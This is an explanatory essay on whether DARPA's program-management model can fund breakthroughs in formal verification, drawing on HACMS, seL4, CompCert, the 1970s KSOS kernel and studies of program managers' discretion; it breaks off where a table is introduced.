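# The DARPA model of program management as a way to fund breakthroughs in formal verification

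## The ARPA model and formal verification explained

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the US military. It organizes this research into programs, each a set of projects with one technical goal, a fixed budget and an end date. Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that software or hardware meets a precise specification. Large proofs can take years to write, and someone has to repair them when the code changes. Can a funder that closes its programs after three to five years produce breakthroughs in this field?

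DARPA's *Our Research*, an archived web page from 2016, gives three to five years as the average length of a program. The agency then moves its resources to other priorities. The people who ran the program typically leave and "may no longer be available to answer questions about their work". A finished proof stays valid after its authors leave, but only for the version of the code it covers.

### DARPA's origin and size

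In response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik 1 in October 1957, the US Department of Defense set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) through a directive of 7 February 1958, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). The agency added "Defense" to its name in 1972. Its first job was to oversee the American space effort while NASA was starting up, according to *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2018) by Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues. In 1960 it turned to risky military technology that private firms were not supporting. Its funding contributed to stealth aircraft, satellite navigation and the internet. It also funded a "mechanical elephant" for the jungles of Vietnam, which one director called a "damn fool" project and cancelled before Congress could notice it.

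DARPA lists an enacted budget of $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026 and a request of $5.039 billion for 2027, up from roughly $3 billion in 2018. It manages this money with a small staff. In 2021 the Congressional Research Service counted slightly more than 200 government employees, including 100 program managers, the temporary officials who conceive and run the programs. The agency reported about the same number of program managers in 2016, when it was running about 250 programs. If the headcount has not changed since 2021, each program manager is responsible for an average of about $43 million a year.

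DARPA has no laboratories of its own. It contracts with companies, universities, nonprofit organisations and federal laboratories, which it calls performers.

### The four elements of the ARPA model

Several newer agencies have adopted DARPA's methods, which are usually called the ARPA model. Azoulay and colleagues tried to define the term by comparing DARPA with ARPA-E, the Department of Energy agency modelled on it. They found four features in both: organisational flexibility, bottom-up program design, discretion in selecting projects, and active management. Their account of DARPA rests largely on interviews and histories, because DARPA has rarely let scholars into its archives, and nearly all their numbers come from ARPA-E. All four authors had worked on a National Academies review of ARPA-E, two of them as committee members.

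Organisational flexibility means freedom from the rules that slow other agencies down. DARPA is separate from the army, navy and air force, whose rivalry was part of the reason for founding it. Its hierarchy is short, with a single layer of six technical offices between the program managers and the director. It can hire outside civil-service rules and pay better salaries, and it employs program managers for fixed terms of three to five years. It can also sign "other transaction" agreements, which are contracts with custom terms on, for example, intellectual property. This flexibility lets a program manager get millions of dollars to a researcher "practically overnight".

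Bottom-up program design means the program manager thinks up the program. Managers at the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of academic science, generally inherit theirs. A DARPA manager talks to military liaisons about what the services need, brings scientists together to ask what might be possible, and looks for a gap where a targeted investment could make a large difference. The manager then pitches the program to the agency's leadership. At ARPA-E, this work can take up to 18 months of a 36-month contract, so most managers there create only one program. A typical program might give ten teams $3 million each.

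The design often includes a numerical target. ARPA-E's GRIDS program on electricity storage, created in 2010, would fund only ideas with a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, and the battery industry later adopted that figure as its benchmark. A manager's initial plan may change, however. Joshua Elliott, a DARPA program manager from 2017 to 2023, said in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs* that candidates pitch a program at their job interview but, nine times out of ten, end up running a modified version or something else entirely.

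Managers have discretion in selecting projects, so they can overrule reviewers or do without them. Most public funders send proposals to a panel of experts and fund those with the best average scores, but panels tend to mark down the novel ideas that DARPA exists to fund. DARPA managers may consult reviewers but don't have to, although their office leadership signs off on the choices. ARPA-E does collect scores, so Goldstein and Kearney, who helped write the paper, could measure how far its managers depart from them. About half of the projects that ARPA-E funded between 2009 and 2015 would not have won on average score alone. Reviewers also disagreed more about the managers' choices than about the proposals that a ranking by score would have selected, which Goldstein and Kearney interpret as a sign of greater technical uncertainty. These findings don't establish that the managers chose better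 than the panel would have.

Managers also put teams together. When DARPA commissioned the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, program manager Robert Taylor passed over Raytheon, a large contractor, for an assembled team that included Bolt, Beranek and Newman, because he thought that team was a better "cultural fit".

Active management means the agency keeps control after awarding the money. The program manager sets milestones in advance, takes quarterly reports, and can change a project's tasks, budget and schedule or end it early. Elliott described working-group calls five times a week, day-long visits to performers, and a meeting of up to 200 people every six months. At ARPA-E, managers lengthened projects and raised budgets more often than they shortened projects or cut budgets, but projects that missed major milestones were far more likely to end early.

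*Funding Breakthrough Research*, by Azoulay and colleagues, itself cites evidence against this kind of control. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder of biomedical research, lets its scientists choose and change their own direction. These scientists publish more high-impact papers than similarly qualified peers whose grants from the National Institutes of Health tie them to aims fixed in advance. The paper responds that in the ARPA model the program manager explores instead of the researcher, by choosing the goal and the mix of projects. The model therefore depends heavily on hiring the right manager.

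The paper treats the four elements as a bundle partly because they all depend on talented staff with real independence. People who have autonomy in one part of the job are better prepared to use it in the others, and may expect to. Some elements also limit the risks of others. A manager who backs proposals that divided the reviewers takes on more risk, but can limit the damage by stopping projects that are failing. Discretion without active management could therefore do worse than an ordinary review panel. The idea of a bundle comes from research on manufacturing firms, where some practices help only in combination. The paper proposes that a funder that adopts only some of the elements will get less than one that adopts all four, but says that nobody has yet tested this on research programs.

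DARPA has not managed its projects in one consistent way. In the 1960s it issued broad calls for ideas and backed good people. Under the director Jack Ruina, program managers had wide autonomy and could carry unspent funds into the next year. George Heilmeier, director from 1975 to 1977, emphasized milestones and go/no-go reviews, in which a project must meet a preset target to receive its next phase of funding. Management loosened again in the 1990s. Tony Tether, who took over in 2001, brought the go/no-go reviews back, and during that period the share of DARPA's money going to university researchers fell by half while the total stayed level. Funded teams reported every quarter throughout. The ARPANET dates from the looser 1960s, so strict milestones cannot fully explain DARPA's reputation.

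DARPA's funding has consistently been temporary. *ARPA*, a 2019 slide deck by Fuchs, lists "Not Sustaining the Technology" among the features of program design. DARPA's backing gives a young technology some credibility with industry and other funders, and others are then responsible for maintaining it.

### What a proof adds to testing

A small example shows what formal verification does. Binary search, the standard way to find an entry in a sorted list, looks at the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the target, and repeats. The program needs a function that takes two positions, lo and hi, and returns a position m between them.

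A specification is a precise statement of what the code must do. Here it could require that, for every pair of 32-bit whole numbers with 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi, the result m satisfies lo ≤ m ≤ hi. The obvious program computes m = (lo + hi) / 2, rounded down.

Tests on lists of a few thousand entries will all pass. But a signed 32-bit integer can hold at most 2,147,483,647. If lo and hi are both 1,500,000,000, their sum is too large and, in many languages, wraps round to a negative number. The function then returns −647,483,648, which is not a position in any list. Java's standard library contained this error for about nine years. Testing every case is impractical because there are about 2.3 billion billion valid pairs, and a machine testing a billion per second would need 73 years.

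A proof covers all the pairs at once. Proving the program above correct requires showing that lo + hi fits into 32 bits. That does not follow from 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi, so the proof fails where the bug is. The usual fix is m = lo + (hi − lo) / 2. The difference hi − lo lies between 0 and hi, so it fits. Half of it lies between 0 and hi − lo. Adding lo gives a number between lo and hi, which also fits, and the proof is complete.

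People make mistakes in proofs, and a proof about real software can have many thousands of steps. Verification researchers therefore write their proofs in a proof assistant, a program such as Isabelle, Coq (now called Rocq) or Lean, which checks every step against the rules of logic. A reader then doesn't need to follow the argument, but does have to trust the checker, the specification and the assumptions behind the proof.

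The specification needs the most scrutiny. A function that always returned lo would satisfy the one given above, but a search that used it would go through the list one entry at a time. A better specification says that m must equal half the true sum of lo and hi, rounded down. The assumptions matter too, because the proof holds only if the compiler and the processor behave as their manuals describe. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), an account of DARPA's best-known effort to build verified vehicle software, lists many other things that can make a system insecure, including weak passwords, bad configuration, side channels and untrustworthy users, but it covers only implementation errors.

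### From type systems to full functional correctness

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying, building and checking systems. Most of them give weaker guarantees than a full proof does. The range of guarantees for the binary search looks like this.

| Technique | What it can guarantee | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Type system | No caller passes text where the function expects a number | Type declarations |
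| Automated analysis | The search never reads outside the list | Some set-up, and time to sort out false alarms |
| Solver-backed verifier | Each function meets a contract written beside its code | The contracts, and hints about each loop |
| Proof in a proof assistant | On every sorted list, the search finds the entry or correctly reports that it is absent | A full specification and most of the argument |

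The methods in the middle rows depend on solvers. A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and looks for values that make it true. An analysis tool can turn each bit of the relevant memory into a variable and use the solver to check whether any combination of values leads to a crash. SMT solvers can also reason directly about integers and arrays. Model checking, a related technique, explores the states that a design can reach. Fisher and colleagues report that engineers at Amazon Web Services adopted it for their distributed systems because they had found testing "inadequate as a method to find subtle errors in design".

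Stronger guarantees take more effort, partly because someone has to write down what to prove. A type takes a word or two, and the full specification of a binary search takes a sentence, but an operating system's full specification has to describe the effect of every request a program might make.

Most of the work goes into invariants, facts that stay true while a program runs. Proving the binary search correct requires the invariant that if the target is in the list, it lies between lo and hi. This must hold at the start, and each pass through the loop must preserve it. A tool may guess an invariant this simple, but no tool can do so for every program, because computability theory rules out a general method for deciding how programs behave. An automatic tool therefore has to check a weaker property, raise some false alarms, miss some errors, or need a person's help.

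This gets worse as programs grow. In an operating system, many functions read and change the same data, and each must preserve every invariant about that data. Adding an invariant or changing a single function can therefore require the prover to go back over code that seemed finished.

seL4 and CompCert are the standard examples of full functional correctness, which means that code does what its specification says for every possible input. seL4 is an open-source microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Its designers proved that it is functionally correct, which rules out buffer overflows and several other common errors, and that it protects the integrity and confidentiality of data. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C source code into a processor's assembly language. Its developers proved that the translation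 preserves the meaning of the source program, so a compiler bug cannot make the compiled program violate properties proved about the source.

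## When verification is ready for an ARPA-style program

A DARPA program manager's pitch has to show that a field can advance a long way within one program. It answers eight questions that George Heilmeier devised. DARPA uses these questions to think through every proposed program, according to the web page that lists them, *Heilmeier Catechism*.

In February 2012 Kathleen Fisher presented the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program, or HACMS, to companies and universities that might bid for the work. Her slides, DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) Proposers' Day* (2012), contain answers to seven of the eight questions and show how DARPA saw the field in about 2011.

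| Heilmeier's question | Answer for HACMS |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do? | Build vehicles that a remote attacker cannot take over |
| How is it done today, and what are the limits? | Office computers rely on virus scanners and patches, which miss unknown flaws. Vehicles rely on isolation and obscurity, and a patch may require a recall |
| What is new, and why should it succeed? | Tools that generate code together with a proof that it meets its specification. Solvers are much faster, and researchers have verified a kernel and a compiler |
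| Who cares? | The armed forces, and anyone who depends on networked embedded computers |
| What are the risks? | Proofs may not scale to a whole vehicle, and verified parts may not add up to a secure system |
| How much will it cost? | No figure |
| How long will it take? | Four and a half years, in three phases of 18 months |
| What are the mid-term and final "exams"? | A red team, meaning security experts paid to attack the vehicles, assesses them at the end of each phase |

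Fisher had better evidence for some of these answers than for others. To show the stakes, Fisher cited the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States, which cost $6 billion, and the Chernobyl disaster, which cost over $300 billion. Neither was an attack, and the slides describe the figures as extrapolations from safety failures. The evidence that the tools might work was more direct. Over two years, IBM programmers had produced about 50 faulty versions of one shared work queue. An IBM tool called Paraglide then generated a correct one, although a work queue is a tiny part of a vehicle's software.

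### Is "verified" a measurable goal?

Azoulay and colleagues offer a more general test of whether the ARPA model suits a field. They set three conditions: a mission with measurable goals, a technology early on its S-curve, and frictions that keep private firms from developing the technology themselves.

Their first condition excludes high-energy physics, which has no practical aim. They also doubt that the model suits the BRAIN Initiative of the National Institutes of Health, because nobody can measure how well scientists understand the brain. HACMS had a practical aim, but it's less clear that a manager could measure progress towards it.

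A machine-checked proof is a good milestone only if its specification is strong, and the specification may be as weak as the first one for the binary search. A team that has promised 10,000 verified lines and is running late can meet the target by proving less about each line. Facebook's analysis tool Infer processes millions of lines of code, according to Fisher and colleagues, but it checks only for null-pointer errors and resource leaks. Measured by lines verified, Infer's result would still rank hundreds of times higher than the seL4 proof, which establishes full functional correctness for only about 10,000 lines.

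Proofs also differ in what they assume. In 2011 John Regehr reported 325 bugs that he had found in C compilers by feeding them randomly generated programs. CompCert, the verified compiler, had a few of them, in a part that the proof did not cover and in the model of the hardware. About six years of processor time turned up no case in which the proved part generated wrong code, so users could rely on the proof if they knew what it covered.

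ARPA-E's target of $100 per kilowatt-hour is unambiguous. To set a target that clear, a verification program has to decide in advance which property the teams will prove, for which code, and under which assumptions. HACMS left much of this open at the start. In *DARPA seeks to beef up embedded computer system security*, Fisher told Infosecurity Magazine that the systems should be "functionally correct and satisfy appropriate safety and security properties", but someone still had to decide which properties were appropriate.

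The program's formal exams measured resistance to attack. The slides define a successful attack as running the attacker's own code, making sensors deliver false values, or preventing users from completing their mission. Resistance to attack is closer to what the armed forces want than a count of theorems, and an attack can expose a property that nobody thought to specify. But the result depends on the attackers' skill and time, and a better attack might succeed where one failed. Verification can therefore meet the first condition only if the program settles the specifications early and also tests the finished system.

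### An old theory with new results

An S-curve plots a technology's performance against the research effort put into it. Progress per unit of effort is small at first, greatest in the middle, and small again near the top. Azoulay and colleagues think the ARPA model works best near the bottom of the curve, where a technology exists but few people have explored it. They think the model is a poor fit for extending an established technology.

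It is hard to say how mature verification was in 2012, because its theory was much older than its practical results. Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare had published the basic methods for proving programs correct by 1969, but practical systems with full proofs were recent. The main CompCert paper appeared in 2006 and the seL4 paper in 2009. A curve for the theory would put the field well past its beginning, but a curve for the size of useful program that experts could prove correct would have stayed close to zero for most of the time since 1969 and just started to rise.

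The second curve is more relevant to a funder that wants working systems. The horizontal axis measures effort, so an old field can still be near the bottom if few people have worked in it. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 formal-methods experts worldwide. But a field that is about to take off and one that is simply too hard both look flat for decades, so the estimate doesn't show which kind formal verification is.

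Some researchers predicted the advance in verification before DARPA acted. In *OS Verification -- Now!* (2005), Tuch, Klein and Heiser wrote that machine-supported verification was "at a turning point". Theorem provers had matured and small, fast kernels had become popular, so they thought it feasible to verify a production-quality operating system. They had an interest in saying so, since Klein and Heiser went on to work on seL4, but their forecast was borne out when the seL4 proof appeared four years later.

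Fisher and colleagues give four reasons why it made sense to try again:

- Processors and memories had improved enormously since 1970, and many verification tools have to search very large spaces.
- Tools had automated more of the work, largely because of better solvers.
- Researchers no longer had to invent a tool before proving anything with it. Many documented tools were publicly available, and people other than their developers could use them.
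- Critical systems had become so complex that their designers needed more than testing. The paper admits that this reason is more subjective, and it concerns the demand for verification rather than its feasibility.

The paper dates from 2017, when HACMS had already produced good results, so hindsight could have shaped the list. But the 2012 slides also rely on solver progress and reusable tools. On one slide, Fisher quoted Gerwin Klein's observation that earlier projects had spent much of their effort on tools and libraries that later ones could build on.

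The evidence on solvers comes from an experiment in which Daniel Le Berre and colleagues ran the winning SAT solvers from the annual competitions of 2002 to 2011 on the problems from 2009. The best solver from 2002 needed about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems, and the best from 2011 needed 40 seconds. (The slides date the faster solver to 2010.) This is a 25-fold gain over nine years, so speed doubled about every two years. Fisher and colleagues call the gain "two orders of magnitude", which would be 100-fold.

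Every solver ran on the same 2011-era machine, so the whole gain came from better algorithms. Faster hardware brought further gains outside the experiment. The experiment has limits as evidence for HACMS. The developers of the latest solvers could have tuned them on the 2009 problems, and competition problems may not resemble those in vehicle software. Solvers also matter more for automatic tools such as Paraglide than for seL4 and CompCert, whose developers worked in proof assistants.

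seL4 and CompCert seem to have mattered most to DARPA. Fisher and colleagues write that these two systems "were crucial to DARPA's decision to fund the HACMS program", because they gave the agency some confidence that it could succeed. HACMS later ran seL4 on its vehicles, so the program depended on it as a component too. National institutes outside the United States had produced both: NICTA in Australia and INRIA in France.

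DARPA therefore entered later than the phrase "nascent S-curve" suggests. Other funders had paid for the slow early part of the curve, and solvers were already improving quickly. But combining verified components into a whole vehicle was still unexplored, and 2012 was early for that narrower technology.

### Why firms did not pay for proofs themselves

The third condition concerns the market. Private firms spend too little on research when others will get much of the benefit. Azoulay and colleagues argue that defence adds further obstacles because national security is a public good and secrecy rules may prevent a firm from selling a military product to other buyers.

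Verification also faced its own obstacles in 2012. Experts were scarce, and proofs delayed products. A proof's value lies in the attacks it prevents, which is hard to put in a budget. Fisher and colleagues add that society has traditionally not held software authors responsible for flaws in their code, so a firm that skips the proof saves money while its customers bear the risk.

Slow code had become a smaller obstacle. seL4 took 227 processor cycles to pass a message, and a comparable unverified kernel took 206. Code compiled with CompCert ran 7 to 12 percent slower than code compiled with gcc, a standard compiler, at its ordinary optimization settings.

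The frictions affected some formal methods more than others. Amazon adopted model checking and Facebook built Infer for commercial reasons. Infer checks a typical code change in less than ten minutes, so developers can run it on every change. The case for public money is therefore strongest for verifying full functional correctness, which is expensive and produces results the customer can't easily see.

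A program may not be able to remove the frictions that justify it. Five years of research can make proofs cheaper and train more experts, but it can't make software firms liable for their bugs or require the armed forces to buy verified products after the program manager has left.

### ARPA's secure kernels of the 1970s

The agency had made at least one attempt before HACMS. In the early 1970s the armed forces wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. Teams of hired attackers had broken into every commercial system they tried, according to Stephen Walker of the Department of Defense, in *The Advent of Trusted Computer Operating Systems* (1980). Researchers proposed moving all security decisions into a "security kernel" that would be small enough to verify and would check every attempt by a program to reach a file or device.

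ARPA paid for one such project at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and helped pay for another at Ford Aerospace, a defence contractor. It also contributed to design work for a kernel for Multics, a large time-sharing system. A parallel kernel at the MITRE Corporation was an Air Force project.

The UCLA group built a kernel that could run Unix programs on a PDP-11 minicomputer. Its leader, Gerald Popek, called the proof the largest practical verification effort in the country. Popek (1978) told ARPA in *Secure Distributed Processing Systems* that the group had written an abstract and a detailed specification of the whole kernel and was proving that the two agreed. The programmers used a simplified Pascal without pointers because their verification tool could not handle them. By 1980 the group had finished about 90 percent of the specifications but only about 20 percent of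 the code proofs.

Ford Aerospace's Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS) was meant to turn the prototypes into a product. Ford and TRW spent eight months on competing designs, and in May 1978 Ford won the contract to build the system. Walker lists DARPA and several other defence agencies as sponsors, each with its own uses in mind. KSOS had to run existing Unix programs at at least half their normal speed, and its developers had to be able to make mathematically sound statements about its security.

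The security rule for KSOS came from a model proposed by MITRE researchers. A program may read data only at or below its own clearance, and may write data only at or above it, so that secrets cannot flow downwards. Proving that the running system obeyed the rule would have required proving that the specification obeyed it, that the code matched the specification, and that the compiler translated the code correctly.

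Ford's team made good progress on the first step, as Ford Aerospace's *Secure Minicomputer Operating System (KSOS) Final Report* (1981) describes. A tool turned the specifications of the 34 kernel calls into about 1,600 formulas, each stating that some operation respected the rule. A theorem prover worked through them overnight and found errors that several rounds of human inspection had missed. One let a program learn from an error code whether another program with a higher clearance existed.

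Even this step remained incomplete. The report gives two figures for the formulas still unproved in February 1980, 315 and 138. An unproved formula could indicate a real flaw, a harmless exception or a weakness in the prover, so the engineers had to examine each one. A false assumption once led the prover to accept an insecure design as secure. The engineers later changed the specification again and had no money left to check the final version.

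They hardly began the second step. They completed only one code proof, for a procedure that compared two security levels, and they had simplified it so much that the report called it "very much a toy example". The third step was out of reach for everyone because compiler verification was, as Walker put it, "beyond the state-of-the-art". The KSOS proofs showed only that much of an earlier version of its design obeyed a simplified rule.

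That rule did not fit the real system well either. KSOS needed maintenance functions that broke it by design, and the engineers could not say in general what "correct" meant for a program allowed to break it. So even a precise model did not give them a complete goal to measure against.

The KSOS software lasted longer than its proof. Perrine (2002), in *The Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS)*, recalls that Logicon took over development in 1981 and that KSOS then ran in Navy and Air Force systems connecting networks of different classification levels. Work on a version for the newer VAX computers ended in September 1988, shortly after the first user logged in, when many other military security projects were also cancelled. Honeywell based a related system, SCOMP, on the KSOS design. *Analysis of a Kernel Verification* calls SCOMP the first commercially available formally verified operating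 system, although the evaluation it reports concerned formal design specification and verification.

These projects left later researchers little to build on. By the end of Ford's contract, each module of KSOS had several descriptions, and generally no two agreed. John Nagle recalled in *Unix (In)Security* (1985) that many of the developers left to found a networking company, Sytek. The proofs that Fisher listed for bidders in 2012 date from 2001 onwards, and none comes from these projects.

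### Readiness or management?

KSOS took about four years and DARPA planned four and a half for HACMS, so the time available can't explain why KSOS produced a toy code proof and HACMS produced flying vehicles with verified software. The remaining explanations are that the field had matured in the meantime or that DARPA managed HACMS better.

The Ford Aerospace project shows plenty of evidence of bad management. SRI International, the subcontractor responsible for the verification tools, developed them in near isolation from the engineers who needed them. The engineers had to travel to SRI to use the verification machine, and their jobs ran only at night. They received a draft handbook for the method several months after they started designing. Because the method seemed difficult, they designed most of the system by other means and revised the specification afterwards. Ford reported success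 when it applied the method in full to internal projects in 1980.

HACMS avoided several of these faults. Its plan made one group of performers responsible for integrating everyone's tools, and required the tool builders to learn about the vehicles and advise the vehicle makers. The program also let researchers write new code with verification in mind, whereas KSOS had to imitate Unix, which made parts of it more complex.

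But the project needed methods and tools that did not exist around 1980, and better management could not have supplied them. Ford's proposal had assumed that the method was ready to use, although researchers had used it only to write specifications. The links from specification to code and from code to proof were "bridged only by claims that it could be done without much trouble". Code proofs turned out to be at least ten times harder than design proofs, and when the contract ended SRI still had no working tool to generate the formulas that code proofs required. The team had to modify every compiler and language tool it used. KSOS ran about ten times slower than Unix, whereas seL4's message passing was only 10 percent slower than that of its unverified rival.

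The UCLA project is a useful comparison because it was organised differently. The university group had no product to deliver and cooperated with the institute that built its verification tool. It got further with code proofs than Ford did, which suggests that organisation made some difference. But it also stalled between specification and code. Two teams with different strengths got stuck at the same step, which points to the tools as the obstacle.

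In the late 1980s, a project that DARPA partly funded produced a machine-checked proof of Kit, a small multitasking kernel, down to the machine instructions. The logic was strong enough by then, but Kit offered far less than Unix or even a practical microkernel. Verification still could not handle a system that people would want to use.

Readiness therefore explains most of the difference, though three projects and one later program are a small sample. KSOS is also an imperfect test of the ARPA model. ARPA provided part of the money, but a National Security Agency official supervised the contract's technical work. No ARPA program manager is among the customer representatives Ford thanked.

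The two cases differ clearly on Heilmeier's third question, which includes why the approach should succeed. The call for KSOS proposals went out in the spring of 1976, while he was director. At that time, any reason to expect a proof of the code to succeed would have been a forecast. In 2012 Fisher could point to a verified kernel and a verified compiler, both of which had been out of reach when KSOS ended. For a program manager considering a new area of verification, the most useful sign of readiness is one complete proof of a system that people want to use, together with tools that outsiders can operate, though a funder that waits for this sign needs someone else to pay for the first proof.

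## The program manager's powers and short tenure

At DARPA, the program manager judges whether a field is ready for a program. The manager canvasses researchers, pitches a program, chooses the performers and puts teams together, then expands, redirects or ends their projects. The studies of this work concern semiconductors, energy and research at MIT. None measures verification, so they can show what managers do and how it affects research in general, but not whether it leads to better proofs.

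### Finding a program

A new DARPA manager often spends a year or more reading, visiting researchers and holding small meetings before writing a call for proposals, according to Piore, Colatat and Reynolds in *NSF and DARPA as Models for Research Funding*. They interviewed 22 MIT professors and 12 current or former agency officials.

Fuchs followed this search more closely in *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* (2010), which draws on about fifty interviews with managers, professors and company researchers who worked on four semiconductor technologies between 1992 and 2008. A single DARPA office funded all four technologies.

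One manager described how a program on silicon-germanium, a material for faster chips, began in the 1990s. Jason Woo, a professor at UCLA, brought in a graph showing how an electrical property changed with the share of germanium. It had only two data points. The manager told him "two dots don't make a program", got a third data point by fax the next day, and sent Woo a small grant. The manager then called a researcher at IBM, learned that IBM was studying the same effect, and gave IBM about $2 million. Eugene Fitzgerald, who founded a company in the field, had already shown the manager similar work.

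Fuchs suggests that the manager may have been the only person who knew what all three were doing. DARPA then required them to present their results to one another at workshops. IBM later invested its own money, and the material reached mainstream chip production.

The story shows how a manager can turn scattered work into a program. It is weaker evidence that the manager caused the success, because IBM was already working on the idea. Fuchs also studied only one office and had no comparison group of similar technologies that DARPA had passed over.

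Managers need more than one possible route to the goal before they pitch a program. One told Fuchs that selling a program would have been impossible without three or four ideas. Another had persuaded the director to fund six teams because nobody knew which design would succeed, if any. This partly answers the objection that the model depends on one person's judgment, since the manager chooses the problem alone but can fund rival solutions.

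### Choosing projects against the scores

DARPA refused to give Piore and colleagues the data they needed to evaluate its projects, arguing that only its contribution to the military mission counts. The best evidence on how managers use their discretion to choose projects therefore comes from ARPA-E, where the manager recommends projects and the director nearly always agrees.

In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) analysed the review scores of 1,216 proposals that ARPA-E received between 2009 and 2015. For each program, they ranked the proposals by average score and set a cutoff so that the number of proposals above it matched the number the manager had funded. In a program on car batteries, for example, the manager funded 9 of 74 proposals, so the cutoff was just below the ninth-highest score.

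Of the 165 funded projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55 percent had scored below the line. The figure would have been about 69 percent if the managers had ignored the scores, so they gave the scores some weight. A high score from one reviewer improved a proposal's chances, while a low score from another made no measurable difference. Managers seem to have looked for proposals that at least one reviewer strongly supported.

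The projects picked from below the score cutoff did about as well as the other funded projects on publications, patent applications and signs of commercial interest, such as private investment. This suggests that managers' discretion did no obvious short-term harm. But managers had picked both groups. A fair test of their judgment would compare their choices with the high-scoring proposals they rejected, which ARPA-E never funded. The outcomes also cover only about five years, and a new energy technology can take decades to affect the market.

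The evidence on startups is also disputed. In Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*, Goldstein says critics wrongly assume that ARPA-E's riskier projects will do worse than others. ARPA-E complained that a study in *Nature Energy* had left out startups that grew out of university research the agency had sponsored.

A funder may get some of the benefits of discretion without such a powerful manager. Piore and colleagues found that managers at the National Science Foundation can also fund proposals out of rank order if a supervisor approves, although few of the professors they interviewed seemed to know this. One professor who had served on the foundation's panels said panel members could judge high-risk research perfectly well if the agency asked them to, which would suggest that panels are cautious because of their instructions.

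Panels have another weakness in verification, where experts are so few that many qualified reviewers of a large proof project will know the bidders or be bidding themselves. But the manager is likely to come from the same small community. Fisher wrote a doctoral thesis on type systems and later chaired a leading professional group for programming-language researchers, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Kathleen Fisher, PhD*. A manager with this background can spot a promising proof technique that an outsider would miss, but may also share the field's blind spots.

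Some observers think managers get too much credit. Good Science Project's *A Scrappy Complement to FROs* argues that many of ARPA's best projects, including the internet, resulted from exceptional contractors. HACMS partly fits this view, since seL4 and CompCert predate the program. Fisher's contribution was to see that such results could be combined in a vehicle and to find people who could do it.

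### Assembling teams

Piore and colleagues compare the manager to a cocktail party host who invites the guests, introduces them and suggests a new topic when the conversation flags. In *An organizational perspective to funding science*, Colatat (2015) tested whether these introductions lead to new partnerships. Using inventions that MIT researchers had disclosed to the university's licensing office, Colatat matched DARPA-funded collaborations with similar ones that had other sponsors. The DARPA-funded research was at least 6 percentage points more likely to involve a new collaboration.

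Matching cannot rule out that DARPA attracts researchers who already like working with new people. New partnerships may also be no more productive than old ones. Still, in 39 interviews, DARPA-funded scientists and managers described an agency that deliberately pushes researchers together, which supports Colatat's explanation.

Managers can get research groups to work together without dictating who works with whom. One told Fuchs that the trick was to write the call for proposals so that the right groups would team up on their own. That manager's program on optical chips required a manufacturing process that existing factories could use, which gave universities and startups a reason to find an industrial partner. Under Tony Tether, many calls required an established company to lead the team. Fuchs found that managers in the office still canvassed, connected and endorsed researchers much as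 before, but they now did so for company-led teams instead of individual scientists.

Team-building may matter more in verification than in semiconductors, because a useful proof needs knowledge that no single group has. Proof engineers know what they can prove, systems programmers know how the kernel and the autopilot work, and vehicle engineers know which failures would be dangerous. For instance, seL4 can keep programs apart, but this protects a helicopter only if its engineers put the flight controls and the untrusted software in separate compartments.

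These groups also need to meet early. Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing code, because verifiers then have to work out from the code and its documentation what it was supposed to do. Programmers who know their code will be verified can choose designs that are easier to prove correct.

The HACMS team for aircraft brought together researchers, a software company and aerospace manufacturers. NICTA supplied the kernel, and Galois, a software company, designed programming languages that rule out common memory errors. Rockwell Collins, an avionics manufacturer, worked with the University of Minnesota on tools for proving properties of a whole system. Boeing adapted the software on its own helicopter. These organisations could have looked for each other without DARPA, but a kernel researcher has little reason to contact a helicopter manufacturer unless someone is paying both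 to solve the same problem.

### Expanding, redirecting and ending projects

ARPA-E's founding law gives managers the authority and the duty to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations, as the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) explains. Goldstein and Kearney examined the agency's internal data in *Know when to fold 'em* (2020) and found that managers changed projects often, especially their timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance.

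Projects that had their time or money cut also produced fewer short-term results than projects of about the same final size. Goldstein and Kearney take this as a sign that managers can limit the damage from risky choices. But the cuts could also have caused some of the poor results by disrupting the work, and nobody can observe what a cancelled project would have achieved.

DARPA often responds to a missed target by changing the target. Piore and colleagues report that the agency tends to set goals higher than anyone expects to reach. When a team falls short, the manager and the researchers first discuss whether the goal was the right one. A project that might have counted as a failure often continues in another form, which is partly why the agency won't estimate its success rate.

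This habit of revising goals could help or harm a verification program. Proofs often stall because the specification is wrong, and correcting it is real progress. But a team can also finish a stalled proof by weakening the specification, and both changes look like a revised goal in a quarterly report. The manager has to understand the mathematics well enough to tell them apart, or pay someone who does.

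Redirecting work can be valuable when the tools change during a program. Elliott told Statecraft about spending $10 million to $12 million over four years on an older kind of language-processing software. When large language models arrived, Elliott replaced most of that system with one, which worked as well or better on the first attempt. A grant that tied the researchers to their original method would have made the switch harder.

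Researchers bear much of the burden of this freedom. MIT professors told Piore and colleagues that DARPA could end a contract in the middle of a doctoral student's thesis, sometimes for budget reasons unrelated to the work. Several had responded by spreading their funding across agencies. The professors also found quarterly reports awkward for basic research, which may not produce results every three months. Both problems seem likely to be worse in verification, where a proof can take years and a student who leaves is hard to replace.

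The professors nevertheless enjoyed working with DARPA, and many valued the people they met through it. Most of the professors had received DARPA funding, so the interviews under-represent researchers it turned away.

### How much of a program one manager sees

A manager's powers end with the job. If an ARPA-E manager spends 18 months of a 36-month term designing a program, only 18 months remain to oversee its projects. The projects in the 2024 study lasted 2.7 years on average, so the manager would have overseen about 55 percent of a typical one.

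DARPA's terms vary more. The table assumes one year of design, followed by a program as long as HACMS, which DARPA planned to run for 54 months.

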